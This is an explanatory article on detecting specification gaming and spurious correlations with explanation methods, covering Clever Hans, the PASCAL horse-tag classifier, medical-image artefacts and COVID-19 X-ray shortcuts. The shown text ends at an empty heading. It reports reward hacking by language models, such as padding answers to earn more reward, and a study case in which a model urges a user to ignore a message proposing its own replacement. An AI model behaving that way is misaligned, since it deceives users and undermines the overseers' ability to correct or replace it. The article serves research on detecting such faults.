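# Using explanations to detect specification gaming and spurious correlations in optimised solutions

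## How an optimised solution can score well on the wrong problem

A trained model or an optimised design can score very well by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answers, or by exploiting a mistake in how someone wrote the problem down. The first fault is common, and machine-learning researchers name it after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Its owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, showed it to crowds in Germany in the early 1900s, and it tapped out the answers to sums, spelling questions and calendar puzzles with a hoof. A commission looked for tricks in 1904 and found none, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then established that the horse was responding to its questioner's movements. Explanations, meaning human-readable accounts of what a solution depends on or how it reaches its output, are one way to detect either fault.

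*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, published in English in 1911) describes a test of addition. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated each test knowing the sum, he got 29 of 31. Trials with large blinders suggested that Hans relied on sight, since he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not.

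Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, then jerked their heads up very slightly when Hans reached the right number of taps. Hans started tapping at the bend and stopped at the jerk. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this sort went the same way.

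### Faults in the objective and faults in the data

An optimised solution is anything that a search or training process selects because it scores well, such as an image classifier, a game-playing agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), an engineering design, a timetable or a program. The process works from a specification, the written form of the problem, which may be a reward, an objective function, a test suite or a labelled dataset. Anything the designer wanted but left out of the specification has no effect on the process.

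Specification gaming is scoring well on a specification without doing what its author intended. When the specification is a reward, researchers usually call it reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The agent earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent was not touching the block. Instead of picking the block up and placing it on the blue one, which is hard, the agent flipped it over so that the bottom face was on top.

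Specification gaming is still common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation function but developers or users did not intend it. Every frontier language model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of their eight settings, five of which involve no coding.

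A spurious correlation is a relationship that holds in the available data but is not part of the intended task and may vanish elsewhere. Statisticians use the term more narrowly, for any correlation that is not causal. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example. The moon drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a statistician would call the correlation between tide and brightness spurious, yet a model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might do fairly well. A decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation is called a shortcut, and a model that uses a shortcut shows the Clever Hans effect.

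Specification gaming exploits a fault in the objective. The Lego reward was wrong, and no amount of extra practice would have corrected it. With a shortcut, the objective may be fine (match the correct labels) while the sample of examples is at fault. If the solution were tested on unlimited new cases from the setting where people will use it, scored by the same formula, a shortcut would lose its score once the accidental relationship was gone, but a solution that games its objective would still score well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) draws much the same distinction for agents, which can competently pursue an unintended goal in new situations even though the designer's specification was correct.

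The line between specification gaming and reliance on spurious correlations is not sharp, partly because "specification" can be defined broadly. Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment in it, and a labelled dataset with an accidental regularity is arguably a flawed specification too. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment, but say that their categories overlap somewhat. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treat loopholes in a reward function as shortcuts.

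One failure can also produce the other. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that has learned from human preferences to score responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains that longer responses are over-represented among the ones people chose, so reward models learn to use length as a stand-in for quality. The language model can then exploit this shortcut by padding its answers to gain reward, which is reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) classifies verbosity under shortcut learning.

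Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) turn this connection into a definition in *Correlated Proxies*. The designer's stand-in reward, P, counts as a proxy for the true reward, R, only if the two correlate over the states and actions that some ordinary "base" policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising P produces a policy that earns less R than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, R is the negative of total commute time and P is average vehicle speed. Under normal human driving, higher speed goes with shorter commutes, but an optimiser that maximises speed alone reaches traffic patterns where this correlation fails. Here too, a correlation holds in the available data and fails elsewhere, but the optimiser itself causes the move away from that data.

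### Why a held-out test misses a shortcut

Developers normally guard against false success with a held-out test. They set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure the score on the part they set aside. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split preserves the same biases on both sides (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*).

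Suppose a mark appears on 95% of positive examples and 5% of negative ones in both the training and test data, with equal numbers of each class. A rule that answers "positive" exactly when the mark is present is right on 95% of each class, so it scores 95%. If the rule is then used where the mark is unrelated to the class and appears on the same share q of both, it is right on q of the positives and 1 − q of the negatives. Its accuracy averaged over the two classes is 50% whatever q is, the same as flipping a coin.

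A larger test set drawn the same way would only make the 95% estimate more precise. Training doesn't favour the intended rule either. If the real signs of the class gave 90% accuracy, a model could score higher by using the mark instead.

The test set contains evidence of the shortcut, but the overall score doesn't show it. Out of 1,000 test examples, 25 are positives without the mark and 25 are negatives with it. The mark-only rule gets all 50 wrong, whereas an equally accurate rule that ignored the mark would get about 47 right. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) groups examples this way, by the combination of class label and spurious attribute. However, someone has to know about the mark to form the groups, and if every positive and no negative had the mark, there would be no exceptions to examine.

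Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of that extreme case. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but no better than random guessing once the positions no longer matched the classes, because it had learned location. At least three rules solve the original task: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on similar data can show which of these rules a network has learned.

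"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" (Geirhos et al., 2020) classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fit only the training data, while others also work on held-out data from the same source. Only the intended solution keeps working when the data change systematically. A shortcut is a rule that passes the held-out test but fails after such a change.

This problem also occurs beyond toy images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that a single training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. Its examples include medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction.

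A held-out test does not expose a gamed objective, because the same faulty formula scores the new cases. An agent that has learned to earn reward by flipping Lego blocks can do the same from starting positions it has never seen.

Developers can check for a shortcut by testing the model on data where the cue no longer predicts the class. To do this, they have to know which cue to vary, and a photograph or a patient record contains a great many candidates. An explanation is useful here mainly because it can narrow them down.

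### From an explanation to a verdict

In *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI*, Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) give "validity" as one reason for wanting explanations in evolutionary computation, a family of search methods modelled on biological evolution. They write that an explanation can distinguish a solution that does the intended job from one that "merely exploits an error in the problem definition" or an accidental pattern in the data. This does not establish how often explanations succeed in doing so. They also define an explanation as a tool for understanding certain aspects of a model or algorithm, which need not capture its full behaviour, so an explanation may omit the error or pattern that the solution exploits.

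Much depends on the kind of explanation:

- An attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to one output, and on images people usually display it as a heatmap.
- A counterfactual is a changed version of an input or situation, which people use to see whether the output changes.
- A model that is interpretable by design, such as a small decision tree, has a decision rule that a person can read directly.
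- For internal features, researchers examine a network's own activity, either with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites that activity as a few active features out of many for people to name, or with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property in it.
- Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a language model produces before its answer or action.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what determines the output. A readable rule is automatically faithful because it produces the output, but the other kinds of explanation can be unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

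Von Osten had an explanation like that. He believed that Hans could hear questions spoken only inwardly. When he blocked the supposed sound, 19 of 20 answers were wrong, and when he let it through, all 28 were right. Pfungst repeated the tests and found that Hans did just as well when not asked the question at all. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Presumably von Osten expected a failure and signalled one without knowing it.

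*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends checking an explanation method by also running it on a copy of the network with random weights. If the findings look much the same for both networks, they are poor evidence about anything the trained network learned.

Getting from an explanation to a verdict on the solution takes three steps:

1. The explanation suggests that the solution depends on some cue.
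2. An intervention test, in which someone deliberately adds, removes or alters the cue, confirms the dependence or fails to.
3. A person judges whether the dependence was intended.

Without an intervention, a finding usually has several possible explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article. The neuron might be responding to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be ordinary grammar. Only sentences that break the training pattern can show which, and Lee and colleagues therefore want explanations stated in a way that an intervention could disprove. Pfungst's deliberate head movements met that standard. So did a test in *Unmasking Clever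 Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, where Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) cut a text tag out of horse photographs and pasted it onto a picture of a car.

Interventions can mislead too. The first blinders von Osten allowed were too small. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could be sure whether the horse had seen the questioner, and it answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted these as trials without sight, so a horse that depended entirely on sight appeared not to need it. Covering part of an image has a related problem. Pathak and colleagues note that the patch may itself introduce an artefact.

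A good comparison changes the suspected cue and as little else as possible. In one setting from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model sorting a user's email finds a message from a colleague recommending a better assistant. One version of the message proposes replacing the email assistant, which is the model's own job, and the other proposes replacing a Slack assistant. The researchers measure gaming by how much more often the model tells the user to ignore the first version than the second.

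A heatmap can show that a model relies on a corner of an image, and editing that corner can confirm it, but no explanation method can show whether the developer intended that reliance. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution depends on who is judging. Bell and Wang reviewed how machine-learning papers discuss spuriousness and found that very few used a formal causal definition. Researchers asked instead whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it held on unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether it did social harm. These criteria can conflict, as when a pattern in a scan holds up in every hospital but no radiologist uses it. In medicine, one may well want a system that uses such a pattern if it improves on the human rule.

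Whether a reward model is wrong to prefer longer answers can depend on the prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two methods of weakening this preference more than doubled the model's failures on prompts where people did want the longer answer.

Surprise doesn't distinguish an ingenious solution from specification gaming either. When AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played the 37th move of the second game, Go players thought its operator might have made a mistake, but the move turned out to be brilliant. Krakovna and colleagues put the move on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego block and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. A developer could write down the intention and have a program compare it with what the explanation shows the solution depends on, but the written intention would be another specification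 and might also have gaps.

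## An image classifier that recognised horses by a text tag

The tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted onto a car came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. A classifier decides which of 20 kinds of object, such as horses, boats or aeroplanes, appear in each photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs came from one online collection of horse pictures and carried its small copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left. The tag was about equally common in the training and test images, so relying on it didn't lower a classifier's test score, and apparently nobody noticed for almost a decade.

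The researchers compared a Fisher vector classifier, a design that predates the widespread use of deep networks, with a deep neural network. The Fisher vector classifier describes small patches of a photograph by their edges, condenses the descriptions into a list of numbers for each of eight regions (the whole image, three strips and four quarters), and gives every number a fixed weight for each kind of object. The neural network was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and then on PASCAL images.

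The Fisher vector classifier and the network were almost level on horses, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks the photographs that contain a horse above those that don't. Over all 20 kinds of object, the Fisher vector classifier was well behind, at 60.0% against 72.1%. In hindsight its result on horses looks suspiciously good, but it would have been a poor warning sign, because the two classifiers were also level on chairs and sofas.

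In the heatmaps, the pixels that contributed most to the network's answer "horse" lay on the horse and its rider, while those that contributed most to the Fisher vector classifier's answer lay on the text tag in the photographs that had one.

When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. In its heatmap, the relevance disappeared from the corner where the tag had been, while the rest stayed the same. Removing the tag hardly changed the network's prediction. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car in a green meadow switched the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

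Editing a few pictures showed that the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag, but not how much this mattered across the test set. To measure that, the researchers compared the share of horses each classifier found in photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share in the tagged photographs, while the network did about equally well on both. If the tagged photographs had been easier for some other reason, such as coming from one source, the network should have done better on them too.

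The tag can't explain the whole score, though. Four fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, and a classifier that relied only on the tag would have had to guess on those. The Fisher vector classifier must also have used other features to recognise horses, and a handful of heatmaps is not enough to identify them all.

### Dividing a score among the pixels

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts from a classifier's score for one answer and works backwards through the layers, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the pixels. It needs access to the model's weights and internal activity, but no retraining. It also works on networks that aren't classifiers, such as the Pinball-playing agent in the same paper.

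The method conserves total relevance from layer to layer, so the relevance scores of all the pixels add up to the output. That is, Σₚ Rₚ = f(x), where Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p and f(x) is the classifier's score for the image x.

A second rule determines how each neuron's relevance splits among its inputs. Suppose input i has activation aᵢ and connects to neuron j with weight wᵢⱼ. Its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and it gets a share of the neuron's relevance in proportion to that contribution. Since an input usually feeds several neurons, its own relevance is the sum of what it gets from all of them:

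Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

A hypothetical neuron has two inputs. One responds to the tag, with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3.0. The other responds to the shape of a horse, with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 0.5. If the neuron's relevance equals the total of 3.5, the tag gets 3.0 and the horse shape gets 0.5. If its relevance were 7, both amounts would double, and the tag would still get six sevenths.

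Negative weights make this harder. Adding a third input with an activation of 1 and a weight of −3 lowers the total to 0.5. The same rule then divides a relevance of 0.5 into 3.0 for the tag, 0.5 for the horse and −3.0 for the new input. As the total approaches zero, the shares grow without limit.

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore used modified rules. For parts of the Fisher vector classifier, they added a small constant to the denominator to keep the shares from becoming very large. For the image network, they handled positive and negative contributions separately. Inputs with positive contributions split twice the neuron's relevance between them, and inputs with negative contributions split minus one times it. In the example, the tag then gets about 0.86, the horse 0.14 and the third input −0.5, which again add up to 0.5.

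Both ways of dividing the 0.5 obey the conservation rule, but one gives the tag more than three times as much relevance as the other. The rule fixes the total relevance, not how it is divided, so a heatmap can obey it and still be unfaithful to the classifier. The edited photographs are much better evidence that the classifier used the tag than the arithmetic is.

The method also differs from sensitivity analysis, an older technique that measures how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. In the two-input example, the neuron's sensitivity to the tag input is 1.5 with or without a tag, but the input's relevance is 3.0 with a tag and zero without one. Relevance is therefore the better guide to what produced a particular answer, but the heatmap cannot mark a missing tag, even if its absence was the reason for the answer "not a horse". Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe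 this as a general weakness of attribution methods in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, and add that they can also miss a dependence on an object's size or on the colours of the image.

Lapuschkin and colleagues point to the eight regions to explain why one classifier used the tag and the other ignored it. The Fisher vector classifier has separate numbers for the bottom-left quarter of an image, so it can give a pattern there its own weight. PASCAL VOC was also small, whereas the network had already learned from ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses. This explanation is plausible, but the two classifiers differ in too many ways for the comparison to confirm it.

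The Fisher vector classifier also relied on a spurious cue for boats, which it recognised mainly by water at the bottom of the picture. A boat below the horizon often counted against the label "boat" because it hid some of the water. The classifier labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

### Sorting the heatmaps of a whole class

Inspecting heatmaps one by one is slow, and a person may not happen to look at the revealing ones. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the heatmaps of a whole class so that a person only has to look at a few groups:

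1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small grid, which for the PASCAL images was 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that resemble it most, which produces a similarity graph.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, and look for a sudden jump between one eigenvalue and the next.
5. Divide the heatmaps into clusters, and have a person work out what the members of each cluster have in common.

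The matrix in the fourth step is the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W contains the strength of the link between each pair of heatmaps, and D is a diagonal matrix of each heatmap's total link strength. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of groups of heatmaps with no links between them.

Suppose there are four heatmaps in two pairs, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair and none between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Now join the pairs with a weak link of strength 0.1 between one heatmap in each. The eigenvalues become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. Only one is exactly zero now, but the jump after the second still reveals two groups. Real heatmaps are rarely in completely separate groups, so the researchers look for jumps of this kind. (They used a normalised version of the matrix, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)

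The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps jumped clearly after the third and fourth. For the network's heatmaps of the same photographs, and for the photographs themselves, the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The clusters therefore reflected something about the Fisher vector classifier and not just differences between the photographs.

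Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies from the clusters. The classifier recognised some photographs by a horse and rider, some by the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition, some by a tag in an upright picture, and some by a tag in a wide picture. The tag presumably produced two clusters because shrinking pictures of different shapes to the same grid puts it in different places. They describe this summary as free of human interaction. The grouping did not need a person, but someone still had to recognise the tag and know that it had nothing to do with horses.

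Both classifiers found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps marked the hurdles. Someone comparing only the scores could have missed this difference and concluded that both used the hurdles as a cue. The network's heatmaps were concentrated on the horse and the rider's knees, so its result may instead reflect the pose, as photographs with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump. The heatmaps are the only evidence that the classifiers differed in this way, whereas edited photographs also support what the heatmaps showed about the tag.

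### An aeroplane shortcut in the better network

The network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had shrunk each photograph so that its longer side was 256 pixels and filled the rest of the square by repeating the pixels at the photograph's border. A photograph of an aeroplane in a clear sky therefore had plain blue bands at the top and bottom. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane photographs in which much of the relevance was on those bands.

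The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object and missed the text tag. They had also compared the relevance per pixel outside the box that annotators had drawn around each object with the relevance per pixel inside it. The ratio of outside to inside was high for the Fisher vector classifier, especially on boats, but low for the network on aeroplanes. An average over a whole class can hide a cue that matters strongly in only some of the pictures.

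To test the suspicion, they filled the bands in other ways:

- Mirroring the picture, cropping it to a square, or using a single random colour all lowered the average score for "aeroplane" on real aeroplane photographs.
- Random noise lowered it most.
- Sky blue lowered it least, and slightly raised it in two example pictures.

They also ran the test on photographs without aeroplanes. Adding plain bands of a suitable colour raised the network's "aeroplane" score, and bands at the top and bottom had more effect than bands at the sides. This fits a network that has learned to associate aeroplanes with plain sky above and below them. The fault is milder than relying on the tag, since the network did not mainly depend on the bands to recognise aeroplanes, but Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that it could cause many false alarms in a camera system monitoring the sky.

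In this case the accidental pattern came partly from how the researchers prepared the images. Someone who searched the original photographs for suspicious marks would not have found the bands.

### Artefacts that move around or are too common to stand out

SpRAy works best on cues that appear in the same place each time, as the tag and the bands did. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested newer versions of it on medical data, where cues are often less consistent. They trained networks on photographs of skin lesions, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

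Some artefacts were already in the data. Rulers often lay beside malignant skin lesions and plasters beside benign ones, and pacemakers were more common in X-rays of enlarged hearts. The researchers added other artefacts to one class at a time. For example, they added a dark circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to 20% of the melanoma photographs. One network classified 87% of skin photographs correctly without the added circle. When every test photograph had the circle, accuracy fell to 28%, and the network mistook 85% of other lesions for melanoma, up from 2%.

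Clustering the pixel heatmaps revealed the circle, which was always around the edge, but not the rulers. Photographs with rulers were scattered among the others, because a ruler can lie anywhere and at any angle. Pahde and colleagues then clustered the relevance scores of the network's internal channels instead of those of the pixels. Each channel responds to some pattern, and they kept only its highest score in each image, which removed the information about position. The photographs with rulers then formed their own cluster.

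Another difficulty is that an analyst who looks for unusual clusters assumes the shortcut is unusual. Pahde and colleagues added static noise to the first second of one channel in half of the electrocardiograms from patients with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The noisy recordings formed a coherent cluster, but it was an inlier, part of the network's normal behaviour for that class. The endoscope's insertion tube appeared mainly in images without disease, and the images showing it were also similar to one another without standing apart from the rest.

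It helped to describe the common behaviour as well as the exceptions. Using a method called PCX, the researchers fitted several typical patterns of internal relevance to each class and then looked at examples of each pattern. One pattern covered 50% of the test recordings for hypertrophy, exactly the share with added noise, and had high relevance on the neurons that responded to the noise. For the endoscopy images, every image in one of the typical patterns for "no disease" contained the tube.

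No single method found every artefact. PCX did not clearly expose the pacemakers, which SpRAy had separated well. When the researchers brightened some of the X-rays, SpRAy and PCX both detected the change, but looking for unusual neurons did not help, partly because brightness is hard to see in a picture of what a neuron responds to. Pahde and colleagues report that they detected every artefact with at least one method. However, they knew which artefacts to look for, and discovering an unknown one is harder. An unusual cluster may also reflect sound medical reasoning that the network rarely uses, so an expert has to judge each one.

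Another problem is that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Pahde and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders as a next step, because they produce more features than the layer has neurons, so each feature is more likely to stand for one concept.

### Correcting a classifier after the discovery

The most obvious remedy for the horse tag is to paint over it in the training photographs and retrain the classifier. This requires the full training set and can take a lot of computation. It also doesn't control what the classifier will use instead, and a Fisher vector classifier trained without the tag could still use the hurdles to recognise horses.

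Most other remedies require labels that record which images contain the cue. Pahde and colleagues reduced the labelling by starting from a few affected images. They trained a linear probe to tell those images from clean ones, which gave them a direction in the network's internal space that represents the cue. They then ranked the remaining images by how far they lay along that direction and checked the highest ones by hand. They found images with rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. The ranking's accuracy depends heavily on the layer used. In one network, an image with a pacemaker outranked one without it 70% of the time at the fourth convolutional layer and 98% of the time at the tenth.

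Several methods can use such labels:

- Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) changes the network's internal activity as it runs. If v is the cue's direction, with length 1, and z is the average activity on clean images, the method replaces the activity a with a − v(v·a) + v(v·z). An image that measures 5 along the direction when clean images average 1 is therefore set to 1, and everything at right angles to the direction stays the same.
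- Right-reason class artifact compensation (RR-ClArC) trains the network further with a penalty on how strongly its answer responds to movement along that direction.
- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) sorts the training images into groups by class and cue, and gives more weight to the groups on which the network does worst.
- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a set in which every group is the same size. It assumes that the network has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight.

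Projection can harm a network's performance if the cue's direction overlaps with a useful feature. When Pahde and colleagues used projection to remove the brightness artefact from one X-ray network, the network's accuracy on normal X-rays dropped sharply.

Bender and colleagues developed counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no labels for the cue. A generator edits each training image just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher, who may be a human expert, decides whether the edit changed the feature that should determine the answer. Suppose a classifier has to recognise blond hair but has seen hardly any blond men. The generator may turn a picture of a blond woman into one of a blond man, which changes the classifier's answer to "not blond". The teacher can see that the hair is still blond, so the edited picture goes into the training data with the label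 "blond". The classifier then trains again, and the cycle repeats.

This adds examples of the missing combination instead of giving extra weight to the few that exist. It can therefore work even when the cue and the class always occur together, where the other four methods do not apply. The teacher only has to know what blond hair looks like and doesn't need to suspect in advance that the classifier uses gender.

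Bender and colleagues compared the methods on five image tasks. In four of them they set a strong correlation between the class and a cue and allowed 1,000 images for the correction. The tasks were to judge:

- the brightness of a small square, where the brightness of the background was the cue;
- whether a face was smiling, where the cue was how opaque a copyright tag in the corner was;
- whether a person's hair was blond, where gender was the cue;
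- whether tissue contained cancer, where the hospital's staining colours were the cue;
- the growth stage of follicles in rat ovaries, where size was a naturally occurring cue.

The table gives average group accuracy in per cent, which is the mean of the accuracies on the four combinations of class and cue. A classifier that used only the cue would score 50%, since it would get two of the four groups entirely wrong.

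| Task | No correction | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.3 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD did best on every task except cancer. The smiling task most resembles the horse tag case, and the uncorrected network there did barely better than one that used only the tag. After the best correction, it was still wrong about one time in five.

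The comparison gave each side an advantage. The four methods that need labels for the cue got perfect ones, which developers seldom have. In most of the experiments, CFKD's teacher was a second network that had learned from data without the artificial correlation, and a developer with such data could simply train on it. Bender and colleagues also tried a human teacher on the squares task, with a weaker correlation, and the correction worked. A teacher that answered at random ruined the classifier, so the benefit came from the teacher's knowledge and not just from extra images. The choice of generator also matters, since the method produced no improvement on the squares and cancer tasks with an alternative generator called ACE.

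Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared the same five correction methods under harsher conditions. Both had worked on CFKD, so the comparison is not fully independent. On most tasks they used only 800 training images and 200 validation images (used to choose settings). In one version of the data, 98% of each class had the usual value of the cue, which left 8 training images and 2 validation images for each rare combination of class and cue. DFR requires groups of equal size, so it could use at most 32 of the 800 training images.

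They found that the methods based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved the networks most consistently. They also reran the methods that need labels for the cue, using labels from SpRAy. This worked much less well, because SpRAy had trouble with complex cues and very small groups. A tag in a corner appears as a compact spot on a heatmap, whereas gender in a photograph of a face involves hair, chin, eyebrows, make-up and other features.

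Even with a good method, it is hard to tell whether the correction has worked. Ordinary validation accuracy has the same weakness as a held-out test. The average over groups is a better measure, but accuracy on a group of two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One lucky answer can therefore determine which version of the classifier a developer keeps, and Delzer and Bender conclude that this makes the choice of model and settings unreliable. CFKD instead uses the share of the generator's edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. This requires no labels for the cue, but the teacher must be able to judge the edited images correctly.

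## Chest X-ray models that detected COVID-19 from the wrong features

Many of the models that researchers built in 2020 to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays were trained on data in which every image contained a cue to its class, whereas only a fifth of the horse photographs had a text tag. X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so the researchers took positive examples from one source and negative examples from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources, medical or not, then separated the classes perfectly.

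In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several of these published models and examined what the networks had learned. The positives came from a GitHub collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negatives were 112,120 X-rays from one hospital, run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For comparison, the researchers built a second dataset entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positives from a group of hospitals and 96,270 negatives from a single hospital. They expected this dataset to contain fewer accidental cues.

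DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive X-ray a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Networks trained on the first dataset reached 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources but 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish dataset reached 0.995 on held-out images from that dataset but 0.70 on the first dataset. The first set of networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing and the second set lost about 60%, so collecting both classes in one region had not solved the problem.

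The drop might also have occurred because the two datasets posed different tasks, since images chosen for scientific papers probably show more obvious disease than those of patients who merely tested positive. The researchers therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. It also remained when they used simpler models, which some earlier work had suggested would be less prone to shortcuts.

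A model can use even an imperfect association between source and disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) pooled X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. A rule that scored each patient by their hospital system's average rate, without using the image, got an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on the pooled images got 0.931 on held-out images and 0.815 at a third institution.

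### Heatmaps and swapped markers

To find out which differences the COVID-19 networks used, DeGrave and colleagues computed heatmaps with a method called Expected Gradients. It compares an X-ray x with many baseline images x′, in this case COVID-negative images from the training data. For each baseline, it blends gradually from x′ to x, measures how sensitive the network's output f is to each pixel along the way, and multiplies this by how much the pixel differs between the two images. The score of pixel i is the average:

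φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here α is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend. If a network's output were just 4 times the brightness of one pixel, and that pixel had a brightness of 0.9 in the patient's X-ray and 0.2 on average in the baselines, the pixel's score would be 4 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 2.8. A pixel can also get a score for being dark where the baselines are bright, so these scores, unlike the heatmaps of the horse photographs, can mark something that is missing.

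The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers (letters that show which side of the patient is which) and arrows that authors had drawn on images for publication. In one positive X-ray, the strongest highlights were in the bottom corners, outside the lungs. In another, the heatmap highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use the diaphragm, the outline of the heart or the edges of the image to assess COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues think these regions probably reflect how patients were positioned and which way the X-ray beam passed through their bodies.

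The researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the pair they show, the negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, which means the predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to one in two. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of almost 99%, because other features of the image also led the network to classify it as positive.

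As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and that four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did. They ran a similar test on the shoulders, which tended to be at the upper edge of positive X-rays and slightly lower in negative ones. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the log odds of COVID-19 by about 6.5, more than nearly all random patches did, but the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 stayed below 1%.

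### Translating an X-ray from one class to the other

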